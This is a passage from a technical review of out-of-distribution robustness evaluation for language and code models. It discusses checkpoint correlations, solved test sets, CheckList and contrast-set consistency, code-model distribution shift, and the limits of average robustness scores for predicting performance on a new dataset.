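The partial correlations are based on comparing a model with itself at different points in training, so they don't directly test whether a model that is more robust than others on one dataset is also more robust on another. That matters for an average like that of Awadalla and colleagues. Fluctuations between checkpoints are often small and partly random, whereas prompted question-answering models were far above the baseline trend. A large difference in how models learn a task could affect most test sets at once even if small fluctuations don't.

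OPT is also poorly suited to measuring these correlations. At the selected checkpoints, every OPT model trained on 128 examples scored within four points of chance accuracy on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS. If a model is guessing on a test set, its residuals there are mostly noise and can't correlate reliably with anything. Of the 21 pairs among seven OOD sets, 15 include at least one of these three.

On the other hand, computing residuals from the same ID score tends to make them agree. If bad luck or extra words lower a model's ID score, its residuals rise on every OOD set at once. This could explain some of the agreement between datasets in the question-answering study. It also makes the negative correlations that Boglioni and colleagues found more notable, because they occurred despite this effect.

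The researchers acknowledge that they studied only one task and no models larger than about 30 billion parameters. Their checks for test data in the pretraining text were mostly inconclusive, though they saw no sign that the models had memorised the test sets outright.

Robustness on a single set can also depend on the training run. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MultiNLI and found that runs with similar ID accuracy differed greatly on HANS. Awadalla and colleagues saw barely any difference between six runs of RoBERTa Large, but they compared averages over fifteen datasets, in which gains on some sets can cancel losses on others.

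### Test sets that strong models have solved

Some OOD sets contribute little to an average because strong models no longer lose accuracy on them. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, collected the combinations of training and test data in 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 and kept 101 of them. They fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters on the training sets and tested a few others, such as Mistral-7B, with prompts.

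For 14 combinations, at least one fine-tuned model scored over 90% on the in-distribution test and lost no more than 3 points on the out-of-distribution test. An 11-billion-parameter T5 trained on MultiNLI scored 91.5% on that dataset and 90.2% on SNLI. Liu et al. and the study of eleven base models both used this pair of datasets. Strong models have little room to rise above the trend on this pair, as with the new Wikipedia questions in SquadShifts.

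Other combinations remained hard, including nearly all those for paraphrases and fact-checking. Models trained on MultiNLI still did badly on DNLI, whose sentences come from dialogues. No question-answering model with an F1 above 90 on its ID test had a similar score on an OOD test. Among models with an ID F1 of at least 85, the best F1 on NewsQA was 66.6.

Gupta and colleagues judge whether a test set is "solved" by the best model, so weaker models may still differ on a "solved" set. They also measured performance drops, not effective robustness. But their results show that models can score differently even on parts of one dataset. Among inference models with at least 85% ID accuracy, the best score was 98.9% on HANS examples with general word overlap, but 70.3% and 71.2% on the other two parts of HANS.

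### Checklists and contrast sets

A high OOD score does not show which skills a model has. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) questions the common assumption that OOD scores in question answering reveal the failures a system will have in use. Gupta and colleagues took a more direct approach and tested for particular failures in two ways.

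CheckList, a method from 2020, tests skills such as handling negation, names and the order of events. Some of its tests are simple examples that any competent model should get right. Others make a change that should leave the answer the same, such as a typo, or one that should alter it. On the task of recognising duplicate questions, all 19 models had over 89% accuracy on the standard test set, but their accuracy on CheckList's 53 tests was lower, with the lowest at 51%. Each model scored above 95% on fewer than 45% of the tests, and on seven tests no model exceeded 60%.

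Larger models generally did better, but not on every test. Accuracy sometimes fell by 10 points from one model size to the next size up. Llama-2-13B, a newer model, was no better than the 11-billion-parameter T5.

A contrast set contains small groups of nearly identical examples, often with different correct answers. A model's consistency is the share of groups in which it gets every example right, so a model that relies on a shortcut should do badly. Gupta and colleagues gave Flan-T5-11B eight examples in its prompt and found that its consistency was much lower than its accuracy on the original test questions. Asking the model to reason step by step did not raise consistency on any dataset.

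Part of this gap is arithmetic, since a model that gets each example right 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets all three examples in a group right only 73% of the time. Still, Flan-T5 had trained on data for all but one of these tasks, so unfamiliarity with the tasks does not fully explain the low consistency.

Gupta and colleagues also found that adversarial tests can make models look more fragile than they are. One of them checked MultiNLI examples that TextFooler had altered and found 35% incomprehensible or too ambiguous to label. Raman and colleagues used TextFooler to compare fine-tuning methods, so some of the errors they counted may have been on examples like these.

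*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of newer models. It tested nine models on six datasets, from film reviews to graduate-level science questions, and measured how consistent their outputs were across 24 configurations of each test. Consistency rose as performance approached its maximum. The study had no baseline to separate consistency from general skill, so it did not measure effective robustness. Still, if consistency depends on how well a model performs the task, a model that is consistent on film reviews may be much less consistent on harder questions.

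### Distribution shift in program code

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts*, fine-tuned five models on tasks such as classifying programs, finding bugs and translating between programming languages. The models date from 2021 or earlier. The study reports changes in score from in-distribution to out-of-distribution data without fitting a baseline trend, so a smaller drop could just mean that a model was better at the task to begin with.

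The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on three program classification datasets. In a syntax shift, the OOD programs have different grammatical structures. In a token shift, they have different frequencies of words such as variable names.

| Dataset and shift | RoBERTa | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | CodeT5 | PLBART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java250, syntax | −12.3 | −12.1 | −6.4 | −10.9 | −8.3 |
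| Java250, token | −11.0 | −10.4 | −6.3 | −9.7 | −9.3 |
| Python75, syntax | −15.7 | −15.2 | −15.0 | −14.0 | −12.6 |
| Python75, token | −1.9 | −2.7 | −1.8 | −1.7 | −4.6 |
| Python800, syntax | +2.0 | +2.1 | +1.5 | +1.3 | +1.2 |
| Python800, token | −9.4 | −9.1 | −8.2 | −9.9 | −8.5 |

GraphCodeBERT's robustness on Java250 doesn't fully carry over to Python75. It has the smallest drop under both shifts on Java250, but on Python75 its drop under the syntax shift is nearly as large as RoBERTa's. On Python75, PLBART has the smallest drop under the syntax shift but the largest under the token shift. The syntax shift lowers accuracy on two datasets and slightly raises it on the third, so knowing the kind of shift isn't enough to predict its effect.

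Shi, Chen and colleagues also tested whether detectors could recognise shifted inputs and so warn a developer that earlier results may not apply. They measured how often a detector rates a random OOD program as more unusual than a random ID program, where guessing gives 50%. For classification under syntax shifts, all nine detectors stayed below 59%, even though the shifts lowered classification accuracy by up to 15.7 points, so a developer can't count on such a detector to warn of a large drop.

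### What an average promises for an unseen dataset

An average over many datasets can be precise and still predict a new one badly. Suppose that a model's effective robustness varies between datasets with standard deviation s, and that a study averages it over n datasets. The average has a standard error of s/√n, which shrinks as the study adds datasets. The typical error when using it to predict a single new dataset is

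s · √(1 + 1/n)

This never falls below s, however many datasets the study includes.

The SNLI-trained models above illustrate the size of the problem, although their scores are raw accuracies. OLMo2 leads OPT by an average of 6.3 points on the seven OOD sets, but the standard deviation of the lead is 13.4 points. A prediction of the lead on an eighth dataset, based on these seven, would typically be off by 14.3 points. If the leads are roughly normally distributed, OPT has about a one-in-three chance of beating OLMo2 on that dataset. The chance would be about the same after testing hundreds of datasets if the mean and standard deviation didn't change.

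This calculation assumes that the new dataset is like a random draw from the same population as the tested ones, which is often too optimistic. The four SquadShifts sets differ from SQuAD only in their text, so an average over them is weak evidence about accuracy on questions that require calculation or long answers. Averaging within a dataset has the same problem on a smaller scale, since Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found large subsets where the overall trend reverses.

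High average effective robustness is better evidence that robustness carries over when nearly all the individual values are positive and the datasets differ in their text, their questions and the shortcuts that work on them. The average can then support choosing one training method over another for a similar mix of uses. It justifies at most a modest expectation of robustness on a particular new dataset, and a few hundred labelled examples from that dataset would usually be more informative. Studies that report an average should therefore also give the value for each dataset.
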